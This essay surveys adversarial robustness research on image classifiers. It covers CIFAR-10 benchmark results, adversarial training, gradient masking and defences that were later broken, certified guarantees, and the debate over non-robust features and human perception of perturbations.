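A paper's stated motive determines what a good test would be. Carlini and colleagues contrast testing a spam filter, which has to stop outsiders who can't see the model, with testing a self-driving car to find its worst possible error. Rando and colleagues ask each paper to say whether it aims at real-world security or scientific understanding, so that others can judge it accordingly. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow, exactly defined problems, even if these don't resemble real attacks.

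In the slides for his 2021 talk on real systems, Carlini wrote that he didn't care whether a defence was robust, only whether "we learn something new". On that view, a real one-point gain in robust accuracy from longer training is worth little, and a defence that fails can be worth publishing if researchers learn why it failed.

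## The CIFAR-10 benchmark: a decade of attempts at a fixed problem

Research on CIFAR-10 has produced many one-point gains and many failed defences. Each 32-by-32-pixel photograph shows an airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. In the standard version of the problem, the attacker knows the whole model and may change every colour value by up to 8/255. The score is the share of the 10,000 test pictures that the model still classifies correctly, and a model that gives every picture the same label scores 10%.

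Researchers have kept the test images, the limit on perturbation size and the measure of robustness the same for years, so they can compare a network from 2018 with one from 2026. In 2025, Rando and colleagues still described robustness to small perturbations as largely unsolved.

### Training on the worst changes

The method behind nearly all the good scores is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as

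min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters and f_θ for the network with those parameters. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the trainer's. In outline, one step of the usual CIFAR-10 recipe goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and make a small random change to each.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and alter the pictures by ten steps of projected gradient descent, 2/255 at a time, to raise the loss.
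3. Hold the altered pictures fixed and compute how their loss changes with each parameter.
4. Nudge the parameters to lower that loss, then take a new batch.

The third step treats the worst change to a picture as fixed, although it depends on the parameters. This is valid for a small change in the parameters because the loss has stopped rising at the worst δ. Shifting δ slightly therefore has almost no effect on the loss, and only the direct effect of the parameters matters. But this holds only if the second step came close to the worst δ. A network trained against a weak attack may learn to resist little besides that attack.

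Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that such a step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. This is less than the eleven gradients counted earlier would suggest, presumably because the attack's ten gradients are not taken with respect to the parameters and so need less computation. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs to be much larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary pictures. It has to give the same answer throughout a small box around each picture, so the boundary between cats and dogs must bend around those boxes.

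Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary network that gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right and none under attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues gets 87.14% right unaltered and 44.04% under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

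| Pictures and budget | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), ℓ∞, 8/255 | 17.5 points |

Only two of the robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Bunzel could match only about half the robust models to ordinary ones of exactly the same design, and counting only those pairs lowers the CIFAR-100 loss to 14.0 points. However, many robust models were trained on millions more pictures than their ordinary counterparts, so the table may understate the loss due to robustness. Some of this loss may be unavoidable in theory, and a company would have to weigh it against the attacks it expects.

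### Why a high score may be false

Nobody can measure robust accuracy by trying every change within the budget. Each of a picture's 3,072 colour values has 17 possible settings, so the number of altered versions has about 3,780 digits. An attack tries only some of them and can miss the ones that fool the model, so the measured score is only an upper limit on the true one.

A defence can get a high score by obstructing the attacker's search. Suppose the linear classifier from earlier, which called a picture a cat if its score was positive, now reports +1 for any positive score and −1 for any negative one. The reported score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero, and an attack that follows the gradient never leaves the original picture. The classifier still returns the same labels as before, and the change that turned the cat into a dog still works, but a careless tester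 would conclude that the classifier resists every attack.

Researchers call this gradient masking. It can also happen when a network is so confident that the computer rounds its gradients to zero, or when a defence adds random noise that makes the gradient point in a different direction each time it is computed. An attacker who notices the problem can usually work around it. In the example, he can compute the perturbation on the classifier without the rounding and use it on the one with it.

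Many published defences scored well because their tests were weak. Two defences from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 are now near the bottom of the leaderboard. One has a clean accuracy of 89% and a robust accuracy of 0.28%, and the other has 94% and 0.26%. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, write that all defences without a proof of robustness have been broken, except those based on adversarial training.

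In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini broke a defence that had appeared that year at one of the top computer security conferences. The model classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly, but when he ran the inventors' own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that moves pictures towards higher loss shouldn't improve accuracy, so he changed one character of the attack code to reverse its direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

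Carlini didn't name the defence, but it was probably Sabre, which the same conference accepted in 2024. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports that he reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0% by fixing one line of its inventors' test code. The inventors added a new component, and he broke that version by changing one more line. They changed the code again, and he broke it by disabling a single line during the attack. He broke the next version by adding a minus sign to one of the attack's settings.

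### A standard attack and a public leaderboard

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack so that researchers would not test their defences only with attacks they had set up themselves. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes it as a combination of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one aiming for any wrong label and the other for particular ones. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error, so it needs no gradient. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail to change its label.

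RobustBench, which began the same year, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and invites other researchers to try stronger attacks. For adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack mostly confirms the original results. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under attack for their CIFAR-10 network, and years of better attacks have lowered that by only about two points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* tested the leaderboard's top models with an attack derived in a different way and got almost the same results as AutoAttack. This agreement makes a large hidden weakness less likely, though both attacks could still miss the same perturbations.

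AutoAttack is less reliable for unusual defences because it doesn't adapt to them. MeanSparse, from 2024, is added to networks that are already robust. It suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, much as the rounding did in the example above. The table compares three networks with and without it, using RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, under the best known attack |
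|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network of 2024 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, best network of 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, best network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

When tested with AutoAttack, all three networks appeared more robust with MeanSparse than without it. But they did slightly worse with MeanSparse against a stronger attack, which replaces the method's non-smooth step with a smooth one when computing gradients. In July 2026, Bunzel still gave the uncorrected figure of 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

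Testing takes a lot of computing, and shortening the tests to save resources is another source of inflated scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced set of attacks on a quarter of the test images, and its robust accuracies were about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's.

### The record since 2018

The table shows the best entry on RobustBench at the end of selected years, by best known robust accuracy.

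| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Extra training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Real |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Real |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Real |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020 and by less than 8 in the next four years. The 2024 network was still first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranked it first in June. Carlini said in his talk that the trend had looked roughly linear in 2020, and that extending the line would have given about 90% by the time he spoke.

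Clean accuracy improved along with robust accuracy, so the trade-off between them has become less severe. Much of the improvement came from extra data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and since 2021 researchers have used image generators to make millions more. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), measured the effect on one network, using a 40-step attack to test robustness. Trained on the original pictures alone, the network reached 77.2% clean and 56.9% robust accuracy. When nine-tenths of its training pictures were synthetic, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%.

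The same team reports a higher score than any on the leaderboard, 74.97% under AutoAttack with 95.76% clean accuracy. Their network is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, whereas most earlier record-holders were WideResNets, which slide small filters across it. The change in design made little difference. When trained for about as long as the 2023 record-holder, their larger transformer beat it by about one point. Most of the remaining gain came from training five times as long. RobustBench doesn't list the result, so the figures come from the team's own test.

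Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. The highest known figure for CIFAR-100 is 42.66%, according to RobustBench. On ImageNet, researchers normally halve the perturbation budget to 4/255, but the 30 models in Bunzel's comparison still averaged 46.7% robust accuracy, compared with 73.1% on unaltered images.

### How far more computing could go

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the 2024 record-holder, wanted to know whether the problem remained unsolved simply because nobody had used enough computing. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from seven generator settings of varying quality. The team then fitted a formula for the loss. For perfect synthetic pictures it reduces to

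L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the part of the loss that remains however large both become. With poorer pictures, the constants B and E change.

Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data. With good synthetic pictures, the best N grows as computation to the power 0.48 and the best D as computation to the power 0.52. A team with 100 times the computation should therefore use a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many pictures.

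By this standard, earlier teams had made their networks too large. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters using the same amount of computation as an earlier record-holder with 267 million. The smaller network scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. They got their best result by training a larger network on 500 million examples, including repeats, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

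The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. A network would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human performance, which the team also puts at about 90%. That is several hundred million times the computation used to set the record, and would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time roughly 3,000 years. The team concludes that progress will have to come from better methods rather than more computing.

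The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run and assumes that researchers keep using the same training method and similar networks. The ceiling is also uncertain, because the formula includes a constant E and so predicts a ceiling whenever the fitted value is above zero. But the conclusion that more computation alone won't get far would hold even if the estimate were a million times too high, because matching people would still take hundreds of times as much computation as the best network required.

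### Pictures that people also get wrong

The team found independent support for the ceiling in the 2,629 altered test pictures that fooled their best network. Three team members classified about 64% of these correctly on average, which was 25% lower than their accuracy on the unaltered versions. If they classified all the other altered pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 classified 44% of the 2,629 correctly.

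Bartoldson and colleagues called a picture valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 pictures were invalid, 28% of those that fooled the network and 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. One altered picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. The other invalid pictures did not clearly show anything.

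A perturbation within the 8/255 budget can change what a CIFAR-10 picture shows. Robust risk makes sense only if allowed perturbations leave the correct label unchanged. If a picture of a horse is altered until people no longer see a horse, "horse" is still scored as the only right answer, so a network with a 100% score would have to give that label anyway. Perturbations that fool an ordinary network look like speckle, but most speckle doesn't fool a robust network, so an attacker has to alter features that people also use.

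Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. These pictures thus explain a good part of the network's errors, but the gap between the network and people remains about 17 points.

The estimate of human performance comes from three people who knew the project. It also doesn't measure the worst case for people, because the attack searched for changes that fool the network. A search aimed at human errors might find more of them, but nobody can compute gradients for a person.

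### A claim of 78%

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and about 78% with a little. The second figure would have been a record by several points.

Their idea came from human vision. The eye constantly makes small jerky movements and sees the edges of a scene less sharply than the centre, so the brain never judges an object from one fixed image. Their network likewise receives each picture at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise and small shifts added to each. They had also noticed that when an attack makes a network misclassify a dog as a car, the network's middle layers often still represent a dog. They therefore took a prediction from each of several layers and combined them with a rule called CrossMax. The rule adjusts the scores so that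 no single layer or label dominates, then gives each label, for example, its third-highest score instead of its average, so an attacker gains little by fooling one layer completely.

Another reason for optimism was that when Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed a picture to make their network classify it as a particular object, the changes looked like parts of that object. Robust networks often behave this way, and the pair suggested that a model will be robust if the attacks on it make sense to people.

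Zhang and colleagues trained the network with the published code and tested it on 100 images, adding one improvement to the attack at a time.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with each gradient averaged over the defence's random noise | 27.5% |
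| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

Using whichever of this attack and a second one worked better on each picture lowered the figure to 10.9%, about what a model would score by giving every picture the same label. CrossMax and the random noise had been masking the gradients. Averaging over the noise is the method Athalye and colleagues used to make their turtle look like a rifle from many angles. Every technique in the table had existed for years, and Zhang and colleagues argue that breaking a defence now takes persistence rather than new ideas.

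A simple check could have revealed the problem earlier. The tester replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every picture has a misclassified neighbour within the budget, then runs the original attack. A competent attack should always find that neighbour, but the one Fort and Lakshminarayanan used found it only 60% of the time.

The first version of the re-evaluation had its own bug. It ran several attacks in a row and measured each change from the previous attack's output instead of from the original picture, which allowed changes up to ten times too large. Fort found the mistake, and the corrected attack still broke the version of the defence that others could download. Zhang and colleagues could not test the network behind the 78% claim because nobody had released it.

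### Guarantees that no attack can undo

A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. One method tracks the range of allowed pixel values through the network, layer by layer, to calculate the lowest score the right label could receive and the highest score any other label could receive. If the first is higher than the second, no allowed change to the image can alter the network's prediction.

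RobustBench includes one network trained for this kind of proof. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its AutoAttack score is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. No adversarially trained network has such a narrow range. But this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, less than half the record-holder's rate.

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for larger networks, though for ℓ2 changes and only with high probability. The system adds fresh random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. The noise on every colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability p, which is more than one half. Then p and σ determine an ℓ2 distance within which an attacker can move the picture without "cat" losing its majority.

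Moving the picture by δ, whose ℓ2 length is r, moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The attacker does best if the copies that the network labels "cat" are those furthest back, opposite to the direction of the move, because these become rarest after it. In this worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the "cat" copies from the rest, so only the position along δ matters.

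Before the move, this position is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. For "cat" to have probability p, the boundary must lie at σΦ⁻¹(p). After the move, the distribution centres on r, and the probability of "cat" falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

This stays above one half as long as the expression in the brackets is positive, which means as long as r is less than

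R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. No change with an ℓ2 length below 0.58 can alter the answer, whatever attacks people invent later, though the answer may be wrong to begin with. This radius covers the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 in Bunzel's comparison.

A guaranteed ℓ2 radius of 0.58 falls well short of the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If every colour value changes by 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, three times the guaranteed radius. The guarantee covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.7 brightness steps.

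More certainty about the label doesn't help much, because the system has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. If all of 1,000 copies are labelled "cat", it can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.62. Reaching a radius of 1.74 at the same noise level would take about four trillion copies, all with the same label. Tripling the noise to σ = 0.75 would also give that radius with p at 0.99, but it would typically change each colour value by about 190 of the 255 brightness steps. A network could hardly recognise a cat 99% of the time in a 32×32-pixel picture with that much noise.

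## Experiments on the fragile patterns that classifiers use

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, but it doesn't explain why an ordinary network is so sensitive. The cause might be a fault that better training could remove, such as memorising chance details of the training pictures. Or the network might have learned faint patterns that help it recognise objects, which an attacker can alter to fool it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment designed to tell these explanations apart.

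### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

On CIFAR-10, the experiment goes like this:

1. Train an ordinary network on the training pictures.
2. For each training picture, compute a small change that makes this network give the next label on the list. A dog becomes a "frog", for example, and a bird becomes a "cat".
3. Relabel the altered picture to match, so that a picture that still looks like a dog is now labelled "frog".
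4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The changes had an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, which is about 2.3 brightness steps per colour value if spread evenly. To a person, every label in the new training set is wrong. A network that learned what people see in these pictures would call dogs "frogs" and get almost every test picture wrong. The network trained on this set labelled 43.7% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It gave only 16.2% of them the next label on the list, which is the label a person would expect it to learn from the training pictures.

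The new network's training data contained no frog labelled "frog". The network must have learned to recognise frogs from something that the perturbations share with pictures of real frogs. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned those quirks, which would be useless on ordinary pictures.

In a second version, the team chose each wrong label at random, so the visible object did not help predict the label. They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine groups of animals. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

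| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The right-hand column is harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in Restricted ImageNet are dogs. Unless the team balanced the test pictures, a network that labeled every picture "dog" would score about 58%.

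The random-label result also has a flaw, because the network could have learned partly from features that people use. Suppose such a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. The shift is too small to make a dog look like a cat. But if the labels are random, the perturbations make the feature slightly higher on average in pictures labelled "cat", and a network can learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier on ten such features and got 23.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with a total of 63.3%. (He gives the total as 88%, but that is the figure for Restricted ImageNet.) With the next-label version he got 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% from the next-label version is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from random labels, although it is lower.

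Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the next-label experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. The new network got 5.8% of the ordinary test pictures right and gave the next label for 65.5%, so it had mostly learned the shifted labels, such as "frog" for dogs. This fits the explanation, since a robust network should rely much less on faint patterns, and perturbations computed on it should carry few of them.

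The team calls these patterns useful but non-robust features. For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled to average zero. It is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

and robust if it remains useful after the worst allowed change to each picture:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

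A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make the second average negative, so that the feature points to the wrong label. Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust.

This may also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn some of the same faint patterns, and a perturbation that alters those patterns will fool both. To test this, the team trained networks of five designs on the relabelled pictures. The original adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures. The result fits the explanation, though five designs are a small sample.

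### Removing the fragile patterns from the pictures

If an ordinary network is fragile because its training pictures contain fragile patterns, training it without those patterns should make it more robust. Nobody can list the patterns, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. This network computes its answer from the values in its second-to-last layer. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels to bring these values as close as possible to those the training picture produced. They gave the new picture the training picture's label. It contained what the robust network used to recognise the training picture, while any other patterns came from the unrelated picture and had nothing to do with the label.

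They then trained networks on the filtered pictures in the ordinary way, with no attacks during training. For comparison, they made another set of pictures using an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
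| Ordinary, on pictures filtered by the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps reduced this kind of network's accuracy by at most two points, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. Ordinary training therefore doesn't always produce a fragile network, because fragility also depends on the training pictures.

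The filtered pictures don't replace adversarial training, because making them requires an adversarially trained network, and they pass on only part of its robustness.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

A network that ignores fragile patterns has less information to work with. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already described an artificial task in which ignoring such patterns inevitably lowers accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

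With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An accurate classifier should therefore use the average rather than the strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the weak features so that their mean is −0.03y, and their average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't alter its sign.

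Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, where δ is now an error rate rather than a perturbation, its robust accuracy is at most

pδ / (1 − p)

against an attacker whose ℓ∞ budget is at least 2η.

The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would with the opposite label. When the strong and weak features disagree, a classifier therefore can't tell whether the strong feature happens to be wrong or someone has altered the weak ones. Let u be how often it sides with the strong feature when they disagree, and v how often it contradicts both when they agree. On clean data they disagree with probability 1 − p, and the weak features are then right. Under attack they disagree with probability p, and the strong feature is then right. So

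clean error = (1 − p)u + pv, and accuracy under attack = pu + (1 − p)v.

If the clean error is at most δ, then u is at most (δ − pv)/(1 − p). Because p is at least one half, accuracy under attack is highest when v = 0, which gives the bound.

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. More training data wouldn't help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

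The conflict arises only if the strong feature is wrong more often than the classifier is allowed to be. If p were 0.999, the formula would limit robust accuracy to 999% at 99% clean accuracy, which is no limit. Nobody has shown that the strong features in real pictures are wrong often enough to create the conflict. People use patterns that survive small changes, and they recognise most photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people can still recognise about 90% of the CIFAR-10 test set after an attack. If those patterns are enough to identify nearly every picture, a classifier could be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use fragile patterns that people ignore.

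A network can also rely on fragile patterns when it doesn't need to. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-feature example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one. Adversarial training finds the robust classifier.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network classified 92.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, while networks trained against changes of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 scored 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. But the network that held the 2024 record for robustness at 8/255 classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, so most of the loss of accuracy in 2018 came from the methods and data of the time. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training pictures are scarce, most clearly on MNIST.

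### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, including Goh's. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no useful patterns. He looked for a change δ that would

minimise L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y),

where L(f, x, y) is the loss of network f on picture x with label y. The first term pushes the target network f towards a wrong label t. The second keeps ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, at the correct label y, which discourages changes that would mean "frog" to every network.

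Nakkiran then repeated the next-label experiment with ordinary perturbations and with his own. "Transfer" is how often a newly trained network also gave the attacker's label. The last two columns are for a network trained only on the relabelled pictures.

| Perturbation | Success on the target | Transfer | Gives the correct label | Gives the next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
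| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network almost every time but hardly ever fooled another network, and a network trained on the perturbed images learned only the features that people can see. These perturbations exploit quirks of a single network, which Nakkiran calls bugs.

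The first row also qualifies the original result. With ordinary perturbations at the usual budget of 8/255, the new network gave the next label more often than the correct one. It still learned something from the faint patterns, since a network that had learned only what people see would have given the correct label far less than 23.7% of the time. But unlike the network of Ilyas and colleagues, it did not rely on them more than on the visible object. Nakkiran used a shallower network and fewer attack steps, so the norm and budget may not be the only reasons for the difference.

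He also trained a network on a task with no fragile patterns to learn. The pictures were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9. After one pass through the data, the network was robust too. But once it had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture.

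Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had meant that only some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, and that removing bugs from networks won't remove those. They also saw Nakkiran's low transfer rates as support for their explanation of transfer, because the perturbations without useful patterns were the ones that failed to transfer.

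This interpretation of both experiments seems right. A defender has to deal with both kinds of perturbation, because an attacker with full access to a network can use either. An attacker who relies on a substitute model mostly needs the useful patterns, because those are the patterns that different networks share.

Eric Wallace also questioned what the relabelling experiment proves. He showed that a network can learn from pictures that another network has mislabelled, even when the pictures have not been perturbed. He suggested that the new network was copying the first one's knowledge through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that this is close to their own claim, because the new network can classify ordinary pictures accurately only if what it copies is useful for classifying them.

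The other objection is to the definition of a non-robust feature. If a fragile but useless feature is added to a robust one, the sum can be called useful and non-robust. Nakkiran considers the definition empty for a similar reason. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the definition allows such cases, but point out that their experiment rules them out as an explanation. A perturbation would flip only the useless part of such a sum. The robust part would still match the visible object, so a network trained on the relabelled pictures would have learned to label dogs as frogs.

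Nakkiran noticed that the experiment also works in reverse. If someone slightly perturbs every training picture but leaves the labels correct, a network trained on those pictures should give a systematically wrong label 43.7% of the time. Nightshade's developers wanted this effect, but this method would require control of the whole training set.

### Fragile patterns and other changes in the data

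Another comment in *Distill* treated small perturbations as one case of a more general failure, in which networks rely on any pattern that predicts the label in their training data and make mistakes when new data lack it. For example, a network trained on photographs reduced to their finest detail, which look plain grey to people, still classified half of the ImageNet test pictures correctly. Adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail, but it can make them rely more on coarse patterns. In one test, it reduced accuracy on images with simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%.

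Kang and colleagues found that such training improved average resistance to six other attacks, one of which used fog. The results are compatible because Kang and colleagues searched for the most harmful fog and averaged that score with the scores for the five other attacks. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small norm-limited changes are a tiny part of what a network should withstand.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) uses the same idea to explain the loss of clean accuracy. If a network recognises aeroplanes partly by blue sky, training it not to use the sky will make it worse on familiar pictures but better on aeroplanes in hangars. The paper recommends relying on features that are causally connected to the label, because these should remain informative when the surroundings change.

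The fragile patterns don't behave entirely like blue sky, however, because they remained just as useful on newly collected pictures. Ilyas and colleagues tested their relabelling networks on CIFAR-10.1, a later set of somewhat different pictures that other researchers had collected for the same ten categories. The next-label network, which had learned patterns that an attacker could easily alter, scored 44%, the same as on the original test set.

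### Whether people notice the same patterns

Researchers often assume that small perturbations mean nothing to people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurred the edges of the picture as the eye does, then computed perturbations that fooled all ten at once. Each participant saw a picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

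The perturbations changed each colour value by 32 brightness steps, four times the usual limit, and people could see them. Elsayed and colleagues therefore needed to check that not just any noise of that strength would cause mistakes, so they also tested pictures with the same perturbation added upside down. The table shows how many participants were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the upside-down one.

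| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with the upside-down perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

About two-thirds of the participants were in the last column, compared with about half if the direction of the perturbation made no difference, so the effect was modest. In another test, neither label was right. For instance, participants saw an aeroplane and had to choose between cat and dog. The perturbation favoured one of the two labels, and participants chose that label significantly more often than chance. This is stronger evidence that the perturbation carries some meaning for people, because noise that only spoiled the picture would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

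With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object. But Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that perturbations can affect people's judgements even without a time limit. They also note that an observer might dismiss such changes as harmless flaws in the image. A person can lean towards "cat" when asked to choose and still be sure that the picture shows something else.

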